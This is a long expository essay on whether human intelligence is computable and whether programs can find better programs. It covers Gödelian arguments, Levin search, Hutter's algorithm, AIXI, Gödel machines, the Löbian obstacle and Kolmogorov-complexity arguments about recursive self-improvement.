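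Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while people are selective and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He regarded human inconsistencies as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He also held that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all. Even if they must, the assumption could be false. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians derived contradictions from it.

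### Penrose's later argument

Roger Penrose defended an argument close to Lucas's in 1989 and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true, and the new argument is meant to work without anyone inspecting a system and finding it sound. Penrose (1996) restates the argument as the reasoning of a mathematician who comes across a formal system F.

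1. The mathematician supposes that F captures every method of proof open to human beings. Penrose abbreviates this supposition as "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". The added statement is true on the supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
5. But the mathematician has just derived G(F′) from "I am F" by human methods of proof. F′ contains all those methods and that statement, so F′ can prove G(F′) after all.
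6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture every human method of proof. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones but thinks it goes wrong at step 2. He adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that certainty about one's own consistency leads to contradiction, even if no computer could reproduce one's reasoning. The proof uses a sentence K that amounts to "I do not believe K". A reasoner can work out that believing K would make its beliefs inconsistent. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe K. But that conclusion is K, so it now believes K and has contradicted itself. Because this reasoning doesn't depend on a formal system, Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty rather than to the mind being computable.

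Penrose replied that people can safely trust their own methods if the trust covers only sentences of the form "this computation never stops". K does not have that form. He describes an imaginary oracle that asserts every true sentence of this form and no false one. Such an oracle could believe in its own accuracy without contradiction, but no program could be one, so the example doesn't show what a computable reasoner could be certain of. The statement that a formal system is consistent does have this form, because it means that a search for a contradiction never stops. A sound program that learned its own rules therefore could not be certain that it was sound, because it would then be able to prove its own consistency, which is impossible. A defender of computable minds can accept that human mathematicians are in the same position.

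Penrose finds this implausible, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. Daryl McCullough, another critic, agrees with Penrose that people cannot formalise their own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes him attributing this to a limit on people's ability to reason about their own reasoning, which gives them no advantage over computers.

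### Ideal mathematicians and machines that err

Penrose's argument assumes an ideal mathematician whose mistakes all get corrected in the end. Real mathematicians are less reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only eleven years later. People also die, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Boyer's observation that everything a human mind ever produces is finite, so a program could contain all of it. Lucas objected that a record of past output leaves out what matters, which is what a living person could still do.

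Penrose concedes that individuals, and even the whole mathematical community, may fall well short of the ideal. He also allows that it may seem reasonable to regard them as computational beings who strive for a non-computational ideal. He asks how such beings could approximate it. But programs can approximate uncomputable things quite easily. Suppose a program has to output whether another program, p, ever stops. It answers "no" first, then runs p and changes its answer to "yes" if p stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every p. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because there is no general way to tell whether the current answer is the final one.

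Turing said in a lecture in February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The limiting theorems apply to machines that never assert anything false. They do not show that mathematicians must do better than a machine that may guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do.

Lucas considered a roughly similar machine, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers, that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop any that led to a contradiction. He replied that such a machine must proceed either at random, in which case it would hardly seem intelligent, or by definite rules, in which case it has a Gödel sentence. According to a footnote, this reply requires that a program could list the statements the machine adds. The final answers of the program that watches p don't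 meet this condition, because they include every truth of the form "p never stops", and no program can list all of those without also listing falsehoods. So Lucas's reply does not apply to every self-correcting machine that follows definite rules.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's or Penrose's. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about the whole-number solutions of certain equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof in any system could settle them.

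If human proof is sound and some machine captures all of it, then that machine's Gödel sentence is true, but no human will ever prove it. If no machine captures all of human proof, the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel's theorem does not settle which is the case. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the idea of unsolvable problems and so implicitly sided with the mind, but that would be Gödel's opinion about mathematics, not a consequence of the theorem.

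Penrose reports that Gödel seemed unable to rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched human mathematical insight. People might even discover it by experience, without being able to see that it was sound. Penrose calls this very far-fetched. He asks how natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which remote human ancestors had no use for, and suggests that selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But someone who thinks the mind is computable can similarly answer that selection favoured a general capacity for learning, which turned out to work for mathematics too.

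### Two later cases for the strong reading

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis also defended the strong reading, but without relying on Gödel. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (*American Scientist*, 2019), they ranked machines by what they can learn. The lowest level is plain automation, followed by rule-based programs, networks that learn from labelled examples, machines that learn without a trainer, and large groups of interacting programs. The top two levels are machines that are creative on their own and, above them, machines that think, understand and are conscious. They found no working machine at either of these levels. They also noted that experts often cannot explain their expertise as rules, and that human creativity and knowledge depend heavily on other people. They concluded that human intelligence is not computable.

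That conclusion does not follow from the ranking. What engineers had built by 2019 does not limit what programs can do, and Denning and Lewis themselves write that no one knows whether machines of the highest kind can be built. The experts' difficulty in explaining themselves supports only the weak reading. If intelligence needs a community, a program may need one too, as Turing expected.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. According to Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they reason that engineering an intelligence like ours would require emulating the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They claim that no complex system, including the brain, can be modelled this way.

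Rapaport's main objection is that "impossible" can mean either that nobody currently knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method could exist, but they often support this with remarks about "existing" mathematics or "any known type" of model. They also appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. By contrast, the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable assumes a solution and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book.

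He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model of a brain. An AI system could get similar results by different means, and people themselves act on very incomplete models of the world. For example, Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. These arguments remove the reason Landgrebe and Smith give for thinking human-level AI is impossible, though they don't prove that it is possible.

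They also confuse being unpredictable with being uncomputable. A one-line program can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Each step is simple arithmetic, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. An error of one ten-thousandth makes the forecast worthless after about thirteen steps. Similarly, a program might behave like a person without being able to predict what any particular person will do next.

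### Testing programs for intelligence

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour (the outputs it gives for different inputs), not to properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe the theorem as a generalisation of Turing's result about halting. If no program can recognise intelligent programs, a search for better ones might seem hopeless without people to judge the results.

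The proof shows that a program that could test for intelligent behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Suppose such a tester could always determine correctly whether any given program behaves intelligently, and let A be a program that does. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If p stops, the new program behaves intelligently. If p does not stop, the new program never responds to anything, which no one would count as intelligent behaviour. The tester's result for the new program would therefore reveal whether p stops, which no program can determine in every case.

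The theorem rules out a tester that is always right about arbitrary programs, but an examiner can still run a particular program and measure how well it does. If the answers can be marked, the examiner can always find the score S(A, t) by stopping the program when its time runs out. A thousand problems at one minute each take at most a thousand minutes, even if the program would otherwise run forever. If the problems are drawn at random from a larger collection, the examiner can also estimate the score on the rest, with a known margin of error.

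The examiner has no guarantee that a program that does well on a thousand problems won't fail badly on the next. This matters a great deal for safety, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out complete guarantees of security. But a search for more capable software doesn't need to recognise every intelligent program. It can reject all the programs it is unsure about, including many good ones, and still make progress if it finds and keeps some that are better than the current best.

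### If human intelligence is not computable

Suppose the strong reading is true, so that some human ability is not Turing-computable. Let f(x) be the answer that people with this ability give to question x. Since f is uncomputable, every program differs from f on at least one question, but there is no question that every program gets wrong. For any finite list of questions, some program stores all the right answers, so only an infinite set of questions can be uncomputable.

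The axioms of the natural numbers, benjayk's example, are a short text, so a program can store them too. Whether the program invented them depends on how it got the text, which the theorems do not cover.

Any program must differ from an uncomputable function f on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise adding a finite list of corrections would produce a program that computes f. But those inputs can be very rare. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let f(n) be 0 unless n is a power of two. If n = 2ᵏ, let f(n) be 1 if program number k stops when run with no input, and 0 otherwise. This f is uncomputable, since we could use a program that computed it to determine which programs stop. There are only 20 powers of two between 1 and 1,000,000, so a program that always prints 0 is right for at least 999,980 of those numbers.

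Software can also surpass people without reproducing what they do. Even if a chess player chose moves by an intuition that no program could copy, the player could still lose to a program that relies on search. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play is computable given enough time. An uncomputable way of choosing moves cannot improve on perfect play.

The same holds for any finite set of tests with written questions and answers of limited length. Some program would equal the best human score, if only by using a table that stores a reply for every possible course of the conversation. For conversations of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possibilities, so nobody could ever build the full table. So if software must fail such tests, the reason has to be that finding and running a good enough program takes too much time or memory, not that the task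 is uncomputable.

The strong reading has more force against unlimited self-improvement. A program that rewrites itself without outside input is still carrying out one computation, however many versions it goes through. If it never asserts a falsehood, everything it will ever prove belongs to a single formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence. People with the powers that Penrose attributes to the ideal mathematician could always add some truth that the program couldn't prove. This is probably the best case for benjayk's view that self-improving software would need outside help repeatedly. However, it applies only to truths of this kind, and the software could still get far ahead of people at everything else.

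The conclusion that software must fall short on most tasks people care about needs a further premise, that the uncomputable ability raises people's scores on those tasks above anything buildable software could achieve by other means with the same time and resources. Penrose comes closest to offering this premise, because he thinks the ability is understanding in general, which people presumably use in almost everything they do. But his proofs are about computations that never stop, and do not show that understanding gives better results than search or learning in medicine, law or programming. People can test the premise in each of these fields by comparing their scores with software's, without first settling whether the mind is computable.

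## Procedures proved to find better procedures

Mathematicians have described algorithms that find other algorithms and proved that they work, although *AI is not enough* argues that no algorithm can determine the right algorithm for an AI, because the attempt would lead to an infinite regress. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for solving any problem whose answers a program can check. Later constructions extend the idea to problems with an exact specification, to prediction, and to programs that rewrite themselves.

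### Levin's universal search

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time.

1. Write every program as a string of bits, in a language in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Give a program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A three-bit program gets an eighth of the time, and a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024.
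3. Whenever a program prints an answer, run the checker on it.
4. Stop as soon as an answer passes.

The condition in step 1 keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Since there are infinitely many programs, a real computer has to work in phases. In phase i it runs each program of length l < i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, and then starts again with a larger i. Many of the programs never stop, but each uses up only its own share.

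If a program of length l prints a correct answer after t steps, and checking the answer takes another c steps, universal search finds an answer within 2ˡ × (t + c) steps, because it gives that program one step in every 2ˡ. If the check is quick, a search that relies on a 20-bit program needing 1,000 steps takes about 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish in about a second. With a 60-bit program that has the same running time, the search takes about 10²¹ steps, or more than 36,000 years on the same computer. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time.

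Hutter also discusses a cruder schedule, which runs programs in the order 1213121412131215... Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, and program k gets one step in 2ᵏ, so the millionth program gets almost no time. But universal search is itself a program on the list, at some number m. The crude schedule therefore gives it one step in 2ᵐ and is never more than 2ᵐ times slower than universal search, whatever the problem. It finds and uses a better search procedure without anyone having specified which program was better.

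### How the checker selects

Running through all programs does not by itself select any of them, as someone objected in the discussion under benjayk's post. The checker does the selecting, as it did in the earlier search for the factors of 8,051.

The answers can also be programs. Suppose the checker runs each candidate on a thousand test problems, with a time limit, and accepts it if it solves at least 900. If any program meets this standard, universal search will eventually find one. benjayk claims that there will always be more powerful seed AIs that no known algorithm can determine. This is false for any improvement that such a test can detect, because universal search is a known algorithm. However, the test lengthens the search. If testing a candidate takes 10¹² steps, finding it with a 60-bit program takes about 10³⁰ steps.

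A program could pass by storing the answers instead of working them out. The preference for short programs gives some protection against this, because a table of a thousand unpredictable yes-or-no answers takes about a thousand bits. If a 60-bit method can work out the same answers reasonably quickly, the search will reach it long before the table.

Universal search is useless when nobody can check an answer in time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the extreme case of a machine that must collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Testing one way of behaving would take that whole lifetime, so the machine could never try another.

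Plain universal search also starts from scratch on every problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver stores successful programs so that later ones can call or copy them. It spends half its time on candidates that build on the latest success and half on fresh starts. Suppose a new problem has a 40-bit solution that contains a 20-bit program found earlier. If a five-bit instruction can call the stored program, the solution shrinks to 25 bits and the search time falls by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. However, overheads can make the search up to eight times slower than its shares of time would imply. Candidates can also change the probabilities that guide the rest of the search, so solving one problem can improve the method for solving the next.

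### Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems

Universal search gains nothing when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, as in Hutter's example of multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers). *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Hutter therefore designed an algorithm that searches through proofs in a formal system rather than through programs.

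The user supplies a program that solves the problem, however slowly, or an exact specification of the right answers. Three processes then run in parallel.

- A tenth of the computing time goes on working through all proofs. Whenever one shows that some program p always gives the right answer and never exceeds a time limit tₚ, the process adds p to a list.
- Another tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the question x that the user wants answered, and noting which program has the lowest.
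- The remaining 80% goes on running the best program found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. Each new run uses whichever program is best by then.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time needed to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

for every program p that has such a proof. The numbers cₚ and dₚ depend on p but not on the question. Nobody has to know p or the proof in advance. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about 2n³ steps, and a method published by Volker Strassen in 1969 takes a multiple of n^2.81. Hutter did not know whether a method with only about n² log n steps exists. If one does, and has the required proof, his algorithm already multiplies very large matrices in little more than five times that method's time limit.

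The constants are so large that the general algorithm is useless in practice. Hutter's estimate of dₚ is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit. For a combined length of 150 bits, this is about 6 × 10⁴⁶. His estimate of cₚ grows exponentially with the length of the proof and is more than 10³⁰² for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters. If the proof search saves its progress, it does this work only once instead of for every question, but even once is impractical. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation for running times hides them, because even 10⁴² counts as a constant.

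He restricted the algorithm to programs with proofs because of Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem. Blum showed that for some problems every program has a faster one, and that no program can generate the whole series of ever faster programs. This is probably the closest result in computer science to benjayk's claim that there is always a better algorithm than the known ones. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and it gives no reason to think that people could find the faster programs either.

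### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

People often use intelligence to make predictions from incomplete information, where no checker or specification can settle the answer in advance. Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for this in 1964. It considers every program whose output begins with the data observed so far, gives each program of length l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, and adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Suppose only three programs fit a series of bits. A 10-bit program outputs 0 as the next bit, while a 12-bit and a 13-bit program output 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability of 0 is 8/11, or about 73%.

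The method favours simple explanations, meaning short programs. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate this for every string, because of the halting problem, and Solomonoff's weights are uncomputable for the same reason. But a computer can approximate both by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity falls whenever a shorter program produces the string, and eventually reaches the true value, although nobody can tell in general when that has happened.

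Hutter's AIXI adds decisions to Solomonoff's predictions. In each cycle it uses the weighted programs to predict the reward from each possible sequence of future actions, then takes the first action of the best sequence. Schmidhuber reports Hutter's proof that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has an exact definition, but no program can carry it out. So intelligence defined as this ideal is not an algorithm, even on the strong reading.

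Programs can still approach the ideal. Hutter's AIXI(t,l) considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Before it starts to act, it searches through proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter describes it as superior to any other agent within the same limits. But choosing each action can take about t × 2ˡ steps, or about 10³³ for 100-bit programs limited to 1,000 steps per action.

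AIXI also treats an agent as separate from its environment and assumes that the agent's future versions will keep maximising expected utility, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A real machine, however, is a physical object that others can damage and that could decide to change its own design. To assess such a change, it has to treat its future self as part of the world.

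### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does assess changes to itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be quite bad, and a program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms describing its hardware, its initial software, the computing resources each operation uses, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Another axiom gives its utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how good it is.

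The proof search looks for a program that rewrites the machine's software, together with a proof that running it now has higher expected utility than keeping the present software. When it finds both, the machine runs the program. The program can replace the problem solver, the proof search itself, or the axioms. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. The only parts it cannot change are a few that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

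The required proof is more demanding than it looks because "carrying on" includes continuing to search, so the comparison takes into account every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were the better choice, the statement that rewriting now is better would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is the best available given those axioms. The axioms must also describe the machine and its surroundings correctly, or a valid proof could lead to a harmful change.

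The Gödel machine's proof search is part of the software that its proofs are about, so the machine doesn't need a second program to improve the improver, a third to improve the second, and so on. Needing those programs would be an engineering version of benjayk's regress. One level is enough because a proof that a rewrite is useful must cover its effects on all later rewrites. The rewrites start from initial software that people wrote and that the machine may later discard completely.

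Some of these proofs could be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof search, the machine only has to show that the change would save more time than it takes to make. It doesn't have to calculate the change's exact utility. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) in a place where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. A short proof would show that it should abandon the enormous set-up phase and start pressing. The machine might then delete its proof search, which would no longer be useful, and end up with a higher utility but less intelligence.

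The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles every case, although the machine needs proofs only about particular rewrites. Programmers adopt most changes without a proof, because the new version performs better. Schmidhuber underrates such testing when he plays down the machine's limit, writing that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". His own earlier success-story algorithm kept changes to a learning program if they led to faster reward and undid them otherwise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

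Requiring a formal utility function excludes many things that people care about. It is easy to write a formula for the length of a delivery route, but not for a good education. Hutter likewise says that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also objects that the axioms behind proofs about the outside world include assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the machine's own memory is reliable. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, the book argues, the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

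### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proofs about a successor become much harder when the successor will act on proofs too. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares study a simplified machine with a safe default action. Another component may suggest a different action, along with a proof in a formal theory T that this action is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the machine takes the suggested action. Its designers can easily argue that it will never do worse than the default, because it departs from the default only when given such a proof, and they believe what T proves.

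Suppose the machine considers replacing itself with a successor that has the same design and also uses T. To repeat the designers' argument, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for any consistent theory of the relevant kind. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved the quoted sentence for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. In the example, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the safeguard useless. If T does not prove that its theorems are true, the machine cannot justify even an obviously safe replacement in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

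Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. A machine that carries on remains a Gödel machine, so it can still rewrite itself later. If its formal system were inconsistent, it might then accept a worthless proof that happened to recommend the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove that its own formal system is consistent.

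Simply letting a machine trust its successor's proofs leads to a different failure. Such a machine might have the task of making sure a button eventually gets pressed. It can prove that waiting is fine, because the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every version can construct the same proof, so none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A machine that uses the standard axioms of set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle means it cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

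One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory, whose reliability the stronger one can prove. A machine that starts seven levels up can make seven rewrites and then has to stop. Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable about a limited class of statements, such as "at no time does the machine destroy the world". A machine using this series can justify any number of rewrites. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean protecting some of its code from change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences about themselves, and proposes two that avoid this.

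The obstacle limits what can be proved about a procedure more than what the procedure can do. Hutter's algorithm always gives right answers if the formal system in which it searches for proofs is sound, but that system cannot prove that the algorithm is always right, because the proof would establish the system's own consistency. People can run the algorithm without such a proof. Similarly, a machine can choose its successor by testing candidates, without proving that the successor's reasoning is always correct.

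### MacFie's IMPROVE procedure

MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, describes a procedure that uses a proof-finding program to find better ones. Such a prover may run forever when a statement has no proof, so its average running time can be infinite. MacFie therefore gives the prover e^(−λc) points for a problem it solves in c steps, where λ is a chosen constant, and zero points if it never stops. The prover's score is its average number of points over problems drawn at random. With λ = 0.001, it gets about 0.90 points for solving a problem in 100 steps and less than 0.01 for solving one in 5,000 steps.

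To look for a prover that scores above some target, the procedure builds the new program's text one bit at a time. In each round, it uses the existing prover to try to prove three statements in parallel: that some correct prover above the target has a text that continues with 0, that some such prover has a text that continues with 1, and that the text is already complete. It then adds the proven bit or stops. A 60-bit prover requires about 60 rounds, compared with about 10¹⁸ candidates for blind enumeration, although a single round may depend on a proof that is very hard to find. IMPROVE runs many of these searches at once with different targets. Whenever one succeeds, IMPROVE starts new searches using the prover it found.

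Andrew MacFie assumes that the initial prover is correct and that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. He also assumes that some prover can be proved from those axioms to be correct and to score above s. He then shows that the scores of the provers that IMPROVE prints approach a limit of at least s, or reach at least s if it prints only finitely many. The result includes no bound on how long this takes, and a new prover can score worse than the one before.

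The procedure avoids the Löbian obstacle because a "correct" prover only has to recognise which statements have proofs, and nobody has to show that the proofs never contradict one another. MacFie notes that if the definition of "correct" also required a prover never to accept both a statement and its negation, the axioms could not prove that any prover met the definition.

### Wang's simulation

Wenyi Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) examines how fast improvement could be, whereas MacFie's result concerns whether it happens. Wang's model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program produces other programs at random with its own fixed probabilities. The system replaces its current program only if the new one has a lower score, which is the average number of further steps needed to reach the best program.

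In Wang's example of four programs, one produces the best program three times out of four and otherwise produces one worse than itself, so it needs 4/3 steps on average to reach the best. Another chooses evenly among all four, including itself. It can move to the best program or to the first one, and needs 8/3 steps on average.

Wang then generated sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The starting program picked from the whole set at random, and each of the others could produce only between 10 and 100 programs. Over ten repetitions for each size, the average number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the set, with a straight line explaining 98.3% of the variation. Each doubling of the set therefore added roughly the same number of steps. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached the best program.

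This is much faster than picking programs at random until the best one turns up, but Wang had calculated all the scores beforehand. Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than examining every program to find the best. The model resembles the search for a hidden 20-bit string, where the evaluator already contained the answer. Its "programs" are lists of probabilities, not working software. The simulation shows that self-improvement can be fast given a quick way to judge which programs will lead to better ones, but it doesn't provide that method.

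Wang suggests rating programs by how well they perform on design tasks with measurable results. A more rigorous alternative would be for programs to reason about their own future behaviour, including later rewrites. Wang calls this problem "Vingean reflection", after the report by Fallenstein and Soares announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), and considers it unsolved.

### Possibility and cost

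These constructions refute the claim that an algorithm can never find a better algorithm. Universal search and Hutter's algorithm find one whenever someone can check the answers or state the problem exactly, provided that the required program or proof exists.

None of the proofs shows that software could reach human-level intelligence this way with realistic computing resources. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes self-improvement through Levin's search as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. A billion computers that had each performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10⁴⁴ steps. Even if each program needed just one step, the bound for universal search would guarantee success only for programs of up to about 148 bits, the length of about eighteen letters of text.

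But this calculation applies to a search that uses no knowledge of the problem. Hutter points out that researchers had already used versions of Levin's search on fairly difficult learning problems. Roman Yampolskiy contrasts brute-force search with a system competent enough in science to design and test its own replacement. Such a system would not have to try every program, but the proofs give no estimate of how much work it would need.

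## Whether a program can produce something more complex than itself

The proofs about universal search don't settle how much computing time it takes to find a better program, but another objection to self-improving software would apply even if computing time were unlimited. A theorem limits how complex a program's output can be, so if a more intelligent program had to be more complex, no program could write one more intelligent than itself.

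### The output bound

The theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which Solomonoff's method also relies on. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed universal machine and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

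Suppose a program p prints q, which is the text of another program. Then p is one of the programs that print q, so the shortest of them cannot be longer than p. If p is in a different programming language from the one used to measure complexity, we also need an interpreter of some fixed length c. Therefore

K(q) ≤ |p| + c.

A 10,000-bit program can print a program a billion bits long, but the complexity of that output is at most 10,000 bits plus the constant. This bound applies only if the program uses no outside input or true randomness. A program that reads a file can print something more complex than itself because the file supplies the additional complexity.

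### Mahoney's series of programs

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents work out for themselves how to improve, without outside input. He excluded genetic algorithms because they select agents by an external test that the agents did not choose.

Mahoney later proposed a formal model, which Yampolskiy summarises. In this model, a goal is a function that assigns a number to every possible output. A program P₁ prints a program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on forever, with each program doing better at the goal than the one before. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows at most in proportion to log n.

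The reason is simple. To print Pₙ, someone needs only P₁, an instruction to keep running each program's output, and the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ |P₁| + log₂ n + smaller terms.

The millionth version can therefore be only about 20 bits more complex than the first, and the billionth about 30.

Yampolskiy concludes from this that very little knowledge could be gained in practice. But the extra bits aren't knowledge in any ordinary sense, because they only record the number of rewrites. A program can satisfy this kind of definition by storing a number as its score and printing a copy of itself with the number raised by one. In a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney himself called a self-improving program he wrote in September 2008 "rather trivial". The theorem shows that any knowledge in the millionth version was already implicit in the first,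 but not how much knowledge that is or how useful it would be to make it explicit.

### Complexity and accurate prediction

The Twitter user atroyn went further and argued that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
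2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Predicting more of the world more accurately means expressing more of its complexity, so a more intelligent program must be more complex.
4. To improve itself, a program would have to print a more complex program.
5. No program can do that.

Step 5 is right, apart from the constant and the few bits for n. The post rejects step 3. An ideal reasoner of the kind Solomonoff described has a short definition, but a bad reasoner can make mistakes in endless ways, and a program that reproduces those exact mistakes has to contain them all. The worse predictor can therefore be far more complex than the better one.

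One commenter compared two programs that describe the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements of the ball's height and draws straight lines between them, and the second uses the formula for a parabola. If each number takes 32 bits, the measurements take 3,200 bits. The parabola takes 96 bits for the starting height, the starting speed and the strength of gravity, plus a short formula. Random errors in the measurements make it impossible to compress the table to the length of the formula, so the second program is simpler, and it also predicts the ball's path better.

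Other commenters suggested that atroyn had in mind a program that is already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy. Any more accurate program would then have to be at least as long, which would nearly justify step 3. But few programs are that short. The first version of a self-improving AI, written by people under a deadline, would almost certainly be longer than necessary, so it could find a better program without exceeding its own complexity.

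### Eventually and now

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. For example, AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. If it uses a fixed sequence of pseudo-random numbers, the source code that produces AlphaZero after one practice game differs by only about four characters from the code that produces it after 10²⁰ games, because only the number of games changes. The two players therefore have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, even though the second plays much better and takes far longer to produce.

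The same omission undermines Yampolskiy's attempted proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He supposes that a program cannot solve problems of some difficulty X, but can solve them after rewriting its own code. The rewriting could count as part of the program's method, so the program was able to solve the problems all along, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it produces.

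The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. Suppose a program needs three hours to rewrite itself, after which it solves each problem in a minute. At noon, someone gives it a problem and an hour to solve it, and it fails. At four o'clock, it solves a similar one in a minute. At noon, the program *would eventually* solve the problem but cannot solve it within the hour. Scores within a fixed time limit, S(A, t), distinguish these two senses, and on that measure the later version is more intelligent. The program also needs to spend the three hours only once, however many problems follow.

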